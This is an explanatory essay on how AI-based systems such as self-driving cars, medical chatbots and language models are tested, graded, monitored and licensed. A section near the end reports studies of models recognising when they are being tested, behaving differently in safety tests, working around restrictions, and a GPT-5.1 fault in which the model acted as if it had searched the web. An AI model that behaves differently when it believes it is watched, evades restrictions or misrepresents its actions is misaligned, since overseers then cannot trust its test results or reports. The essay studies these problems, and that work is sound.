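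Such searches can find only groups that the test set contains, and what they find is still a correlation. If the worst group consists mostly of people with umbrellas, testers can return to matched pairs and edit the umbrellas out. If the detector still misses the same people, something else is the cause, perhaps their dark coats.

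## Can experts examine such a system as they examine people?

Driving examiners decide in under an hour whether a learner may drive alone, though they don't know exactly what the learner's judgement relies on either. They cannot swap the background behind a pedestrian or put the learner through a million simulated trips, as testers can with an AI system, and few learners could state all the rules of good driving.

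Britain's practical driving test takes about 40 minutes. Candidates must already have passed a theory test, which includes video clips of developing hazards. The examiner checks the candidate's eyesight, asks basic questions about car safety and directs a route over different kinds of road. The candidate also reverses or parks, and spends about 20 minutes following road signs or a satnav. The examiner can't control the traffic on the route, so each candidate meets a different sample of cyclists, vans and impatient drivers.

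A driving fault is dangerous if it puts someone or something in actual danger, and serious if it could have. A candidate fails with one fault of either kind, or with more than 15 lesser faults. These limits are exact, but no rule defines how close to a cyclist is potentially dangerous, so the examiner judges it from the whole situation, including the street, the speed and whether a van is coming the other way.

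A 40-minute driving test is almost worthless as a statistical sample. A driver who crashed once every ten hours would still have about a 94 per cent chance of finishing it without a crash. The examiner learns more by noticing small faults, such as a late glance in the mirror, that tend to go with bigger ones. This works because human drivers are alike in many ways, but a machine may not be like them.

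### The case for licensing machines

Michael Sivak and Brandon Schoettle of the University of Michigan argued for testing self-driving cars much as states test drivers. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Why Self-Driving Cars Should Be Required To Pass Driving Tests*, they reasoned that automated cars will differ from one model to another, as people differ in eyesight and experience. An article in Scientific American argues that because governments test cars as machines and drivers as people, a self-driving car, which is both car and driver, should pass both kinds of test.

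Military aviation has the same division. Costello (2020), in a doctoral thesis on clearing naval aircraft to fly, describes approving the aircraft as an engineering process and qualifying the pilot as "largely a trust process". A commanding officer who qualifies a pilot is trusting that person's decisions when something goes wrong. An aircraft that flies itself has no pilot to trust, so confidence in its decisions needs another basis.

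In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, argues for certifying autonomous weapons instead of insisting on human control at the moment of firing. One of her examples of human control failing is from 1994, when US fighter pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. Cummings would require proof that a weapon that chooses among moving or unexpected targets performs significantly better than people in similar circumstances, and she thinks commanders would then be obliged to use it.

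Cummings's standard is for certification, and it doesn't specify which situations a tester should use or how many. She also wrote that engineers did not know how to test such systems, because they could not predict when a vision system would misidentify something. Her argument does establish that putting a human in charge doesn't guarantee good recognition.

The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), which advises the US Department of Defense, considered something like a driver's licence for autonomous systems. IDA's *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (2016) starts from the premise that comprehensive testing is impractical for a system whose response to the same input can change as it learns. Under IDA's framework, an authority would license a system only for the conditions in which testing had shown it to be dependable, and evidence would continue to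 accumulate during development and use. This resembles how people gain responsibility at work, and it doesn't require anyone to specify the system's behaviour completely in advance.

A familiar routine may also reassure the public. *Driver's licenses for autonomous systems* (Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues, 2026) suggests that licensing procedures such as driving exams may build trust better than technical checklists do. That may be right, but trust is only useful if the examination deserves it. People know from experience roughly what to expect of a person with a driving licence, and they might expect the same of a licensed car.

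### Mcity's two tests

The most developed proposal comes from Mcity, the Michigan test centre behind the trained traffic described earlier. Its directors, Henry Liu and Greg McGuire, argued for it in *Autonomous vehicles should have to pass a driver's test*, an article in The Hill. They wrote that they had roughly 50 tests and had found several deficiencies in unnamed commercial systems. Because they want the industry to adopt their own centre's method, the published results are more useful than the article.

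*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) called the two parts of its assessment the Driver Licensing Test and the Driving Intelligence Test. The first, now called the Behavioral Competency Test, covers known situations in which people are expected to drive reliably, according to *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). That paper cites a study in which more than 90 per cent of automated-vehicle crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. If that is typical, a test of basic skills is useful even though it includes few unusual events.

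The test covers 14 skills, each with between 33 and 99 cases. For a vehicle cutting in, the researchers took 11,701 examples from recorded traffic and calculated how hard the test car would have to brake to avoid a collision. A case counts as high-risk if it requires harder braking than people used in 99 per cent of such events. The researchers leave out trivial cases and those harder than any that people managed, and choose more cases from the high-risk end. The car attempts each case three times and fails the whole test if it collides even once.

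The Driving Intelligence Test uses Mcity's trained traffic on a complete route to estimate the car's crash rate in ordinary driving. An examiner could give a human learner the first kind of test on a track, but not the second.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied both tests in simulation to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. The system passed on 6 of the 14 skills. The table gives some of the results.

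| What the car had to handle | Attempts ending in a collision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A vehicle cutting in | 0% | Pass |
| A pedestrian at a marked crossing | 0% | Pass |
| A pedestrian crossing elsewhere | 79% | Fail |
| An oncoming vehicle drifting into its lane | 71% | Fail |
| A vehicle turning left across its path | 56% | Fail |
| Turning left across oncoming traffic | 2.6% | Fail |

Rates of 2.6 and 79 per cent both count as a "fail", so an engineer needs the rates as well as the verdict. These aren't crash rates for real driving, because the test overrepresents difficult cases. Passing all 36 cut-in cases would rule out only failure rates above about 8 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, even if they were a random sample of such cases.

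Avoiding collisions is only part of driving well. About 81 per cent of the time, Autoware overreacted to the vehicle cutting in, and a human examiner would probably mark down a learner who did this. Liu and colleagues rate such behaviour on a five-step scale from aggressive to ultra-conservative, but the rating doesn't affect the pass mark.

In the Driving Intelligence Test, Autoware drove about 3,500 laps and had an estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the rate for human drivers. To check the simulation, the researchers measured how often the simulated human traffic crashed. The rate was 2.93 per million miles, close to the 3.00 in Michigan's records.

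The laps also revealed faults that nobody had designed a test case for. When another vehicle edged into a small roundabout at a particular position, Autoware planned a new path and then stayed stuck. The developers fixed this after the researchers reported it. Autoware also stopped in the middle of a junction to give way to a car facing a red light, because the software that predicted other cars' movements ignored traffic lights.

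However, none of these results concern recognition, because the researchers bypassed Autoware's perception and gave its planning software the true position of every road user, including the pedestrians it hit. Testing decisions separately is reasonable and makes the cause of a failure clearer, but a system could pass both parts of the test in this form and still be unable to tell a pedestrian from a picture of one on a poster.

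A smaller demonstration did include recognition. A Tesla Model 3 running Full Self-Driving software version 12.5.5 drove on Mcity's track using only its own sensors, while robotic platforms moved a dummy car and a dummy child into its path. The car passed all ten cases, five for each of two skills that Autoware had failed in simulation. Ten passes are too few to rule out a failure rate of 25%. The researchers present the exercise as a demonstration that the method works on a real vehicle, not as an assessment of Tesla.

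### Why a short examination works for people

Autoware's results with pedestrians show how we may go wrong if we interpret a machine's pass as we would a person's. Autoware avoided the pedestrian in all 150 attempts at a marked crossing. An examiner who saw a learner do this would assume that the learner would also avoid people elsewhere. But without the crossing, Autoware hit the pedestrian in 78 of 99 attempts.

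Those cases may have been harder, since a pedestrian who steps out unexpectedly gives less warning. More generally, an examination samples a small part of what a candidate may have to do, so the result is useful only if performance on that part predicts performance on the rest. For people it usually does, because learners have had years of practice at seeing, walking and guessing what others intend before they start to drive, and examiners can take those skills for granted.

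Professional examinations rely on even more assumptions about the candidate. *Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 18* (2026) describes credentialing as verifying everything a job requires, including completed education and passed examinations. A medical examination does not need to check that a candidate can recognise a face or understand that a frightened patient may leave something out. A language model could pass the same examination without any of the experience that human candidates normally have.

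Dreyfus and Dreyfus argued on theoretical grounds in 1992 that a network without a human background would not share our sense of a reasonable generalisation. An examiner therefore cannot assume that a machine shares that sense.

The brothers also complained that the success stories of their time came from training many networks and publicising the one that did best on additional test cases. The same practice would undermine a licensing examination. If an unfit network has a 5 per cent chance of passing, a developer who trains 50 of them independently has a 92 per cent chance of getting at least one through. An examiner can reduce the problem by keeping the cases secret, limiting the number of attempts and generating new situations each time, as Mcity's simulated traffic does.

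The argument about background may apply less to current language models, which have learned from an enormous amount of human writing and may have picked up much of our sense of what is reasonable. But we still need evidence of how much a pass predicts. We have the records of millions of human drivers who passed their test, but no such records of earlier candidates like a new network. D'Amour and colleagues found that even networks trained in the same way could have equal test scores and behave differently in stress tests.

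Machines are also easier to examine than people in some ways, because they don't tire and an examiner can restore them to exactly the same state before every case. Mcity's first test had 783 cases with three attempts at each, far more than a learner driver could reasonably be asked to take. If thousands of cars run identical software, one very long examination can serve them all, although any fault it misses will be in every car. Licensing machines therefore makes most sense if the examination is much longer and more varied than the one for people, and if human judgement is used to grade it rather than to justify keeping it short.

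### Who decides the right answer?

It takes an expert to judge whether a system has described a scan, advised a patient or drafted a contract well, but not to recognise a collision. Requirements based on human perception avoid part of this problem because a system only has to do as well as people, but they don't help when competent people give different answers.

The simplest method is to ask several people and take the majority's label. If three people are each right 80 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 89.6 per cent of the time. But mistakes are often not independent. If all three overlook the same faint mark, they will all choose the wrong label.

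An expert panel can discuss a case before deciding. In *Grader Variability and the Importance of Reference Standards for Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Diabetic Retinopathy* (2018), Krause, Gulshan and colleagues compared majority decisions about photographs of the retina with the decisions that specialists reached after discussion. The most common reason for a difference, at 36 per cent, was that the majority had missed microaneurysms, tiny swellings in blood vessels that appear as small red dots. A specialist who is alone in noticing a dot can point it out in a discussion but would be outvoted in a majority decision. However, discussion takes more time, and a confident specialist can persuade the others of something false.

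A contract or an engineering drawing may have no single right answer for experts to agree on. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses *blind pairwise comparison* to judge work from 44 occupations. Experienced professionals write tasks based on their own jobs, and one of them completes each task. Another professional in the field then compares that work with a model's, without being told which is which, and says which is better or whether they are equally good. Experts can use everything they know in this comparison without having to state it as rules.

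Human graders in *GDPval* agreed with one another about 71 per cent of the time. Guessing would give roughly 50 per cent. Ignoring ties, suppose one piece of work in each pair really is better and each expert independently picks it with probability $a$. Their rate of agreement is then:

$$a^2 + (1-a)^2$$

This equals 0.71 when $a$ is about 0.82, so each expert would choose wrongly almost one time in five. But the same figure could arise if experts never made mistakes and simply valued different things, such as brevity and thoroughness. Asking the experts for their reasons, or showing them the same pair again later, would help distinguish these explanations.

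Pairwise comparison also gives only a relative result. A model's report can beat a mediocre human report and still contain an error that would ruin the client. The comparison is blind only if graders can't recognise a model's style, and they may vote for a report with weaker content because its formatting is polished.

*Rubrics* are lists of criteria that experts write in advance for judging an answer. Arora, Wei and colleagues (2025) built *HealthBench*, also at OpenAI, from 5,000 conversations about health. With the help of 262 doctors, they produced more than 48,000 criteria, each worth between −10 and 10 points. The score for an answer is:

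$$\frac{\text{points for all the criteria it meets}}{\text{total of the positive points available}}$$

Suppose a rubric gives 10 points for telling someone with chest pain to call an ambulance, 6 for asking when the pain began and 4 for explaining clearly, and subtracts 8 for recommending an unsafe drug. An answer that does all four things gets 12 out of 20, or 60 per cent. A grader can check each criterion separately, and anyone can see where the points came from.

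In the same example, an answer that recommends a different unsafe drug gets full marks if nobody thought to list that drug in the rubric. Good advice elsewhere in the answer can also make up for a dangerous mistake, unless one serious fault is enough to fail, as in a driving test. Each rubric only partly specifies what a good answer is, and only for a single conversation, so the next conversation needs another. Experts also have to break their judgement down into separate features, which is how the Dreyfus brothers say beginners work. An expert might think an answer would frighten the patient out of seeking help even though it meets every criterion.

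Because people cannot check thousands of answers every time a model changes, both projects also use *model graders*, language models that judge other models' answers. OpenAI's automated grader for *GDPval* agreed with human experts about 66 per cent of the time, only 5 percentage points less than the experts agreed with one another. In five of seven areas, the model grader in *HealthBench* matched doctors' judgements of the criteria better than the average doctor did. These are good results, but they do not show that the experts were right.

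Model graders also have faults. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) cites studies in which replacing the grader changed a benchmark score even though the answers stayed the same, and in which a grader gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own. The second effect is worrying when a company uses one of its models to grade another.

### What a judge cannot perceive

Mahran offers a mathematical explanation of these disagreements. Suppose two retinal photographs differ only by one small red dot, and a judge cannot see the dot. To this judge the photographs are the same. Let $P_A(s)$ be what judge $A$ perceives when shown case $s$. Two cases are equivalent for the judge when:

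$$s \equiv_A s' \iff P_A(s) = P_A(s')$$

The judge's perception sorts all possible cases into groups whose members the judge cannot tell apart. Mathematicians call this a *partition*. The judge's conclusion depends only on what the judge perceives, so it is the same for every case in a group.

Now let $G(s)$ be the set of acceptable answers to case $s$. Mahran calls a test *gradable* by $A$ if:

$$s \equiv_A s' \implies G(s) = G(s')$$

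The retinal test does not meet this condition if "early disease" is the right answer for the photograph with the dot and the wrong one for the photograph without it. A judge who cannot see the dot, and so accepts or rejects that answer for both photographs, will be wrong about one of them, however careful the judge is and however much experience they have with other photographs.

Harder questions help only if the judge can grade them, and another judge helps only by distinguishing a pair of cases that all the existing judges confuse. By this argument, three copies of one model are a poor panel, and a specialist who is worse on average may still be valuable if that person notices different things.

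The argument also limits what experts can learn from examining a system that detects patterns they cannot. If a network correctly reports disease from a pattern that no doctor can see, doctors who judge only from the photograph will mark it wrong. Training the network on their marks may then make it less accurate.

The result is close to a truism, and real perception is less clear-cut than the proof assumes. A tired specialist may see the dot in six looks out of ten, so repeated looks help. Testers can also give a judge more information. For example, a later examination of the patient may reveal the disease, and a judge who has that result can mark the network's answer correctly without seeing the dot. The argument matters most when no later outcome will settle the question, or when it will come too late. Even then, testers can use it only to decide where to look for judges' errors, not to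 estimate how often judges will be wrong. Before relying on a judge's marks, testers could collect pairs of cases with different known answers and check which pairs that judge can tell apart.

### When a good result does not carry over

Accurate marking does not make up for an examination that leaves out part of the job. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues at the University of Oxford and elsewhere gave ten medical scenarios to 1,298 people in Britain. The participants had to say what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home.

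When the models received the scenarios directly, they identified a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases on average and chose the right level of care in 56.3 per cent. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2 per cent. These participants did no better than the control group on either measure.

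The models had the medical knowledge, but people often gave them incomplete descriptions and did not always adopt the models' correct suggestions. Neither standard medical question sets nor conversations with simulated patients predicted these failures. This is strong evidence against licensing a medical chatbot on its examination results alone.

The study is weaker evidence about today's chatbots, since its three models date from 2024 and newer ones may be better at prompting users for missing details. The participants also imagined their illness from a written description, so they had no real symptoms to check when answering a model's questions. Dreyfus and Dreyfus warned in 1992 that what people say they would do after reading about a situation is unreliable and varies with the wording. Real patients might do better because they know their own symptoms, or worse because they are frightened.

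To allow for this problem, IDA's licensing scheme would in some situations certify only particular combinations of people and systems that work dependably together. A hospital might license a model for use by its triage nurses but not by patients at home. To extend the licence to patients, examiners would have to test the model with members of the public who describe their symptoms in their own words, and include those people's decisions about what to do in the result.

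## Do test results hold once the system is in use?

A test result for a learned system describes one version of the system under the conditions of the test. When either changes, the result can stop being true without anyone noticing. A driving licence, by contrast, can reasonably last for decades because people adjust to most changes in roads and cars without a new examination.

### How a result goes out of date

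*Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations a system encounters in use and those in its training or testing. It can happen because the world changes. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a pedestrian detector trained on summer pictures and then used on people in winter clothes. The pictures look different, although the right answers are the same. A failing camera can have a similar effect by adding noise to every image.

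These two problems need different remedies. A backup camera helps when the first camera fails, but its images show the same winter coats. Neither remedy helps if a dog runs into the road and the network learned from street scenes labelled without a category for dogs, because every label the network can give the dog is wrong.

Users and their requests also change. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured how often several of OpenAI's models misbehaved in ChatGPT. The rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more while one model was in use than it changed between that model and the next. OpenAI also adjusted the models' instructions while they were in use, so users probably don't account for all of the variation. Some people change the input on purpose, for example by painting lines on a road so that a car mistakes them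 for lane markings.

Developers can also make a result out of date by updating the system, as Waymo did in August 2025, or by moving it to a new place. A hospital that buys a network tested elsewhere may have different scanners and patients.

### Predicting performance in a new setting

Old results would be of little use to that hospital if every move reshuffled the ranking of the available networks. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that it often doesn't. They compared the accuracy of many models on familiar and new kinds of data, including satellite images and wildlife photographs. The models' two scores usually lay close to a straight line, whatever the design of the model and however long it had trained:

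$$\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{new}}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{old}}) + b$$

Here $A_{\text{old}}$ and $A_{\text{new}}$ are a model's accuracies in the two settings. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts each accuracy into a position on a bell curve, where going from 98 to 99 per cent is a larger step than going from 50 to 51. The numbers $a$ and $b$ depend on the two settings.

Suppose $a = 1$ and $b = -0.6$. A model with 95 per cent accuracy in the old setting would have about 85 per cent in the new one, and a model with 85 per cent would have about 67 per cent. Both become less accurate, but the better model stays ahead. Someone who has measured a few models in the new setting can fit the line and use it to predict the accuracy of others.

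The correlation was weaker for some artificially damaged pictures and for a collection of tissue images. D'Amour and colleagues' 50 networks also had almost the same score on the ordinary test but very different scores on pixelated pictures. This is compatible with a strong correlation, because a straight line can closely fit the scores of models that vary widely in quality and still be useless for choosing between two models with the same score on the ordinary test.

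Later research has extended the finding and also weakened it. Baek and colleagues showed in 2022 that where the line holds, the rate at which pairs of networks agree follows nearly the same line. Testers can measure agreement without knowing the right answers, so they can use it to estimate accuracy in a new setting. But Teney and colleagues found real datasets on which models that scored higher in the old setting did worse in the new one. In such cases, a buyer who chose the top-scoring model would get one of the worst for the new setting. This can happen when a model improves its old score by relying on a shortcut that fails elsewhere.

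The hospital therefore has a reason to shortlist the networks with the best old scores, but it still needs a sample of its own scans to check whether the line holds there.

### Monitoring a system while it runs

Since nobody can foresee every shift, engineers often add a *runtime monitor*, a component that checks the system during use and intervenes when something seems wrong. For a simple robot, the monitor can compare the braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle, which a laser measures directly. But a camera doesn't directly measure whether the network has missed a pedestrian, and the network's confidence isn't a reliable guide because networks can assign high confidence to wrong answers.

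One common approach is *novelty detection*, which measures how unlike the training data an input is. Engineers run the training images $x_i$ through the network and store its internal numbers for each, $h(x_i)$. For a new image $x$, the monitor calculates the distance to the closest training image:

$$d(x) = \min_i \lVert h(x) - h(x_i) \rVert$$

Next, the engineers choose a threshold $t$. They can calculate $d$ for ordinary scenes that they kept out of training and set $t$ so that, for example, $d$ exceeds $t$ for only 5 per cent of those scenes.

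During use, the monitor raises an alarm whenever $d(x) > t$. The car may then slow down, rely on another sensor, hand the decision to a person or stop.

The threshold determines how many errors the monitor misses and how many false alarms it raises. In this invented example, a network handles 10,000 scenes and gets 100 wrong.

| Threshold | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
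| High | 40 | 60 | 99 |
| Medium | 70 | 30 | 495 |
| Low | 90 | 10 | 1,980 |

Lowering the threshold from high to medium catches 30 more errors and adds 396 false alarms, about 13 for each extra error caught. Lowering it from medium to low adds about 74 false alarms for each extra error caught, so the low threshold is worth choosing only if a missed error is more than about 74 times as bad as a false alarm.

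That might be true if a false alarm causes only a second of gentle braking. But as Ferreira and colleagues point out, a car that stopped for every object it sensed would be of little use. Stopping can also be dangerous. *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, a review of crashes by Understanding AI, found that all but one of the possible mistakes by Waymo's cars involved stopping in the wrong place or for too long. One of them happened on a freeway.

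Handing over to a person helps only if they have enough time and judge the situation better than the system does. In January 2026, a Waymo car correctly stopped for a school bus, but the remote worker it asked about the bus gave it the wrong answer.

### Why unfamiliar does not mean wrong

Even a perfect novelty detector, one that flagged every unfamiliar scene and nothing else, would miss many errors. Suppose 2 per cent of scenes are unfamiliar, and the network gets 10 per cent of those and 0.5 per cent of the familiar ones wrong. In 10,000 scenes, it would make 20 errors on unfamiliar scenes and 49 on familiar ones. The detector would catch 29 per cent of the errors, and nine in ten of its alarms would be for scenes the network got right.

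Ferreira and colleagues recommend judging a monitor by how many wrong outputs it catches rather than how well it recognises unfamiliar inputs. They also recommend testing it on each kind of threat, since a monitor that handles fog well may be poor at detecting an overturned lorry.

Errors of context are especially hard to catch this way. The face on the side of the bus in Ningbo probably looked much like other faces, so its distance from the training data may well have been small. A monitor that uses the network's own internal numbers also can't detect differences that the network doesn't represent. If the network represents a pedestrian and a poster of one in the same way, $d$ will be small for both.

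Novelty detection is still useful because it shows where the test results are least reliable. In the invented example, the network is 20 times as likely to be wrong about an unfamiliar scene as about a familiar one.

### When the test is part of the context

A test is itself a context, so a system that responds to context may behave differently in a test than in use, whereas a tax program calculates the same tax in both. In 2015, US regulators revealed that Volkswagen's engineers had programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and pollute less during them. A language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone programming it to.

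To study how easy ordinary tests are to recognise, Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. In each of six groups of tests, it classified at least 98.9 per cent of the transcripts as tests. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. It also mistook 5.4 per cent of real conversations for tests. Many of these seem to have come from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

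A model that can recognise a test when asked may not otherwise think about whether it is being tested. In tests for scheming (a model covertly pursuing its own goals), GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned being in such a test in 26.8 per cent of cases, compared with 0.018 per cent in real use. These figures count only what the model wrote down. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that its tests indicate a weakening of several properties that let people monitor AI systems.

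Recognition matters most if it changes what the model does. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) examined how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in the safety tests than in comparable real situations, the opposite of the worry that models behave better when they think someone is checking.

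The gap seems to depend on what a model infers the test is for. Telling the models that they were in a test made no significant difference, but explaining its purpose did. Correct and incorrect explanations moved the results substantially in opposite directions. The gap was also largest for the models that most often stated the wrong purpose in their reasoning. For example, a model that infers that a test measures persistence might work around a restriction that it would respect for a real user.

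So a poor test result can make a model look more dangerous than it is in use. The study doesn't rule out that other tests make models look safer than they are, and its comparison depends on how closely the test situations match the real ones.

### Testing on samples of real use

Developers can avoid most of these clues by testing a new model on real conversations. OpenAI described a version of this, called *production evaluations*, in December 2025, and Williams and colleagues describe the method more fully. They draw messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, remove details that identify the user and keep each conversation up to that point. The new model then writes the next reply. The researchers use an automated audit to look for new kinds of misbehaviour, and other models to count how often each known kind occurs. After the release, they repeat the count on the new model's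 real conversations to check how well the test predicted these rates.

The conversations come from people who allow OpenAI to use their data. None come from business accounts or include an attached file. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 per cent of the replayed conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real conversations.

Replayed conversations predicted changes better than a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release. The replayed conversations predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these cases, while the difficult prompts did so in 7, about as many as guessing would.

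But when the researchers forecast the rates for GPT-5.4, assuming that nothing would change from the previous model worked about as well as replaying conversations. Replaying gave a better forecast for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour and a worse one for the other 9. It did better for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed most, which are the ones a developer most needs to forecast. The method is therefore still worth using, but its warnings are better supported than its exact figures.

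The method would also have caught a new problem in GPT-5.1, which sometimes used its web browser as a calculator and behaved as if it had searched for something. OpenAI traced this "calculator hacking" to a training bug that rewarded superficial use of the browser, according to a passage that the forum user Jayjader quotes. Williams and colleagues found the behaviour when they later replayed old conversations with GPT-5.1. They don't say that the method would find a much rarer problem.

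The same behaviour caused the largest error in the GPT-5.4 forecast. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of their large errors came from differences between the replay software and ChatGPT's, not from changes in what people asked. With a perfect copy of ChatGPT's software, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

The conditions of real use are hardest to reproduce for models that act on other computer systems. An unreleased model can't safely repeat a task on live systems, because it might do the damage that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate those systems' replies, using records of the original task and a copy of the code. A third model, asked to tell real sessions from simulated ones, mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5 per cent of the time, close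 to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. When the imitating model didn't have the records and the code, the figure was 11.6 per cent.

Outside researchers cannot access these conversations. Forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, were wrong by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent data. That is accurate enough for outsiders to roughly check a company's own figures.

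Like any random sample, replayed conversations can miss rare failures, so OpenAI considers traditional tests better for risks that are rare but severe.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo probably has the largest published record of a learned system in use. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. The table gives the number of crashes with a reported injury per million miles, whoever was at fault.

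| Area | Miles (millions) | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Crashes with a serious injury or a death were 95 per cent less frequent. This works out to about 3 such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Crashes that injured a pedestrian were 93 per cent less frequent. Waymo groups deaths with serious injuries, and the mileage is still too small to establish much about deaths alone.

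The human figures come from police reports and official estimates of how far people drive. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two human drivers collide after driving 100 miles each, they have one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. A Waymo that crashes once in 100 miles has the same crash rate as each of those drivers, but would look twice as bad if compared with one crash in 200 miles.

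About 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo raises the crash rate it uses for human drivers. This correction is uncertain and may differ between cities, but it hardly affects the conclusion, since the reduction would still be about 74 per cent without it.

The percentages also depend heavily on the human drivers in each city. Waymo's injury rate is higher in San Francisco than in Phoenix, but its reduction is larger in San Francisco because the human rate there is more than three times the rate in Phoenix. Anyone predicting how the cars will do in another city should look at both rates.

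The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, reached a similar conclusion from older data in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The data cover about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Researchers read the companies' crash reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. For these crashes, Waymo's rate was 68 per cent below the human rate overall and 81 per cent below it for crashes with injuries. In Austin, Waymo's overall rate was 4 per cent above the human rate, but the sample there was small.

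*Rise of the machines* reports that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40 per cent less often. This fits Waymo's figures, in which front-to-rear collisions make up almost half of the remaining injury crashes.

The IIHS analysis is independent, but it relies on mileage that Waymo chose to publish. Companies must report crashes but not miles, so outsiders can't calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors. Reading every report by hand will also become impractical as fleets grow. *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (Axios, 2026) concludes that there is still no common standard for judging safety claims.

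The evidence now supports the claim that Waymo's cars have a lower rate of injury crashes than the average driver on the streets where they operate, although a critic quoted by Northeastern Global News (2025) said it was "a leap to say they're safer than humans". The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo says it can't yet calculate a comparable crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Its comparison also doesn't adjust for the time of day and includes hardly any driving in snow.

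Koopman also objects that the cars drove most of the miles with earlier versions of the software. Waymo's reduction in serious crashes was 94 per cent at about 220 million miles and 95 per cent at 271 million, so recent versions are unlikely to be far worse on average. But a smaller change could easily go unnoticed in a running total, so separate rates for each version would answer the objection better.

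### How a good average can hide a local failure

In Austin, one of Waymo's best cities in the table, its cars had 84 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The city's school district also recorded at least 24 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses. The average can look good despite these failures because a rare situation contributes very little to it.

Suppose a car meets a stopped school bus once in 10,000 miles, passes it illegally 5 per cent of the time and injures someone in one of every 10,000 illegal passes. The number of injury crashes that this adds per million miles is:

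$$10^6 \times 10^{-4} \times 0.05 \times 10^{-4} = 0.0005$$

Waymo's rate would rise from 0.67 to 0.6705, a change too small to detect, even though the fleet would have illegally passed about 1,360 stopped buses over 271.3 million miles.

When an Austin television station asked Waymo about the school buses, the company replied that its cars have 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do. That is a good reason to want the cars on the road, but it isn't evidence that they drive safely around school buses. Koopman proposes a stricter standard, that a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver in any specific situation.

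Nobody could check this standard if it were taken literally, because testers can always divide situations more finely. It is workable for situations that people have already identified as important. For school buses, the missing figure is the number of stopped buses the cars encounter. Waymo could estimate this by matching its cars' locations with the buses' routes and times.

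## What do regulators and armed forces accept as evidence?

US carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the federal standards cover things like brakes and lights, not how well a car recognises situations. So no federal rule required Waymo to work out how often its cars would meet a stopped school bus before it put them on the road. Armed forces, aviation regulators and vehicle authorities in many other countries want evidence before a system goes into use. They built their procedures around written requirements and have adapted them to learned systems in different ways.

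### How the US military changed its test rules

For about 70 years, the US Air Force kept developmental and operational testing separate and put new equipment into service once it had passed both. The US National Academies (2023), in *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems*, concluded that this process fails for AI. Engineers have to retrain a model whenever conditions change, so it keeps returning to developmental testing after passing operational testing.

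The National Academies' committee found that the Air Force had no standard process for testing AI, and recommended testing throughout a system's life. Such testing is harder in a war than in a company, because commercial tools for monitoring and retraining models are often designed for a constant fast connection. A unit near the front may not have one, so it may have to retrain and retest a model itself.

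In 2023 there was also no department-wide guidance on testing AI. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) took effect that December and provided much of this guidance for operational testing. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) then added guidance for developmental testing.

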